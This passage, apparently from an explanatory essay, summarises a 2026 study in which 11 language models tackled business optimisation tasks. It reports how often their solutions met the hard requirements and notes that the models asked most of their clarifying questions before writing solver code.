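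Newer models do much better, though on different problems. *OR-License* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave 11 recent models the original materials from 31 business optimisation tasks. Depending on the model, 45% to 88% of the solutions met every hard requirement. Grok 4.6 had the highest share, and 69% of the errors the researchers identified in its solutions came from misunderstanding the client's objectives and preferences or from mishandling uncertainty.

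The models could question a simulated client at any time, but they asked at least 87% of their questions before writing any solver code. Wang and colleagues found that, for some models, later questions were more likely to resolve a specific problem. A supervisor who hadn't thought about secrecy would have little to say about it at the start. She would be more likely to mention it after seeing route A, but by then most of these models would have stopped asking questions.
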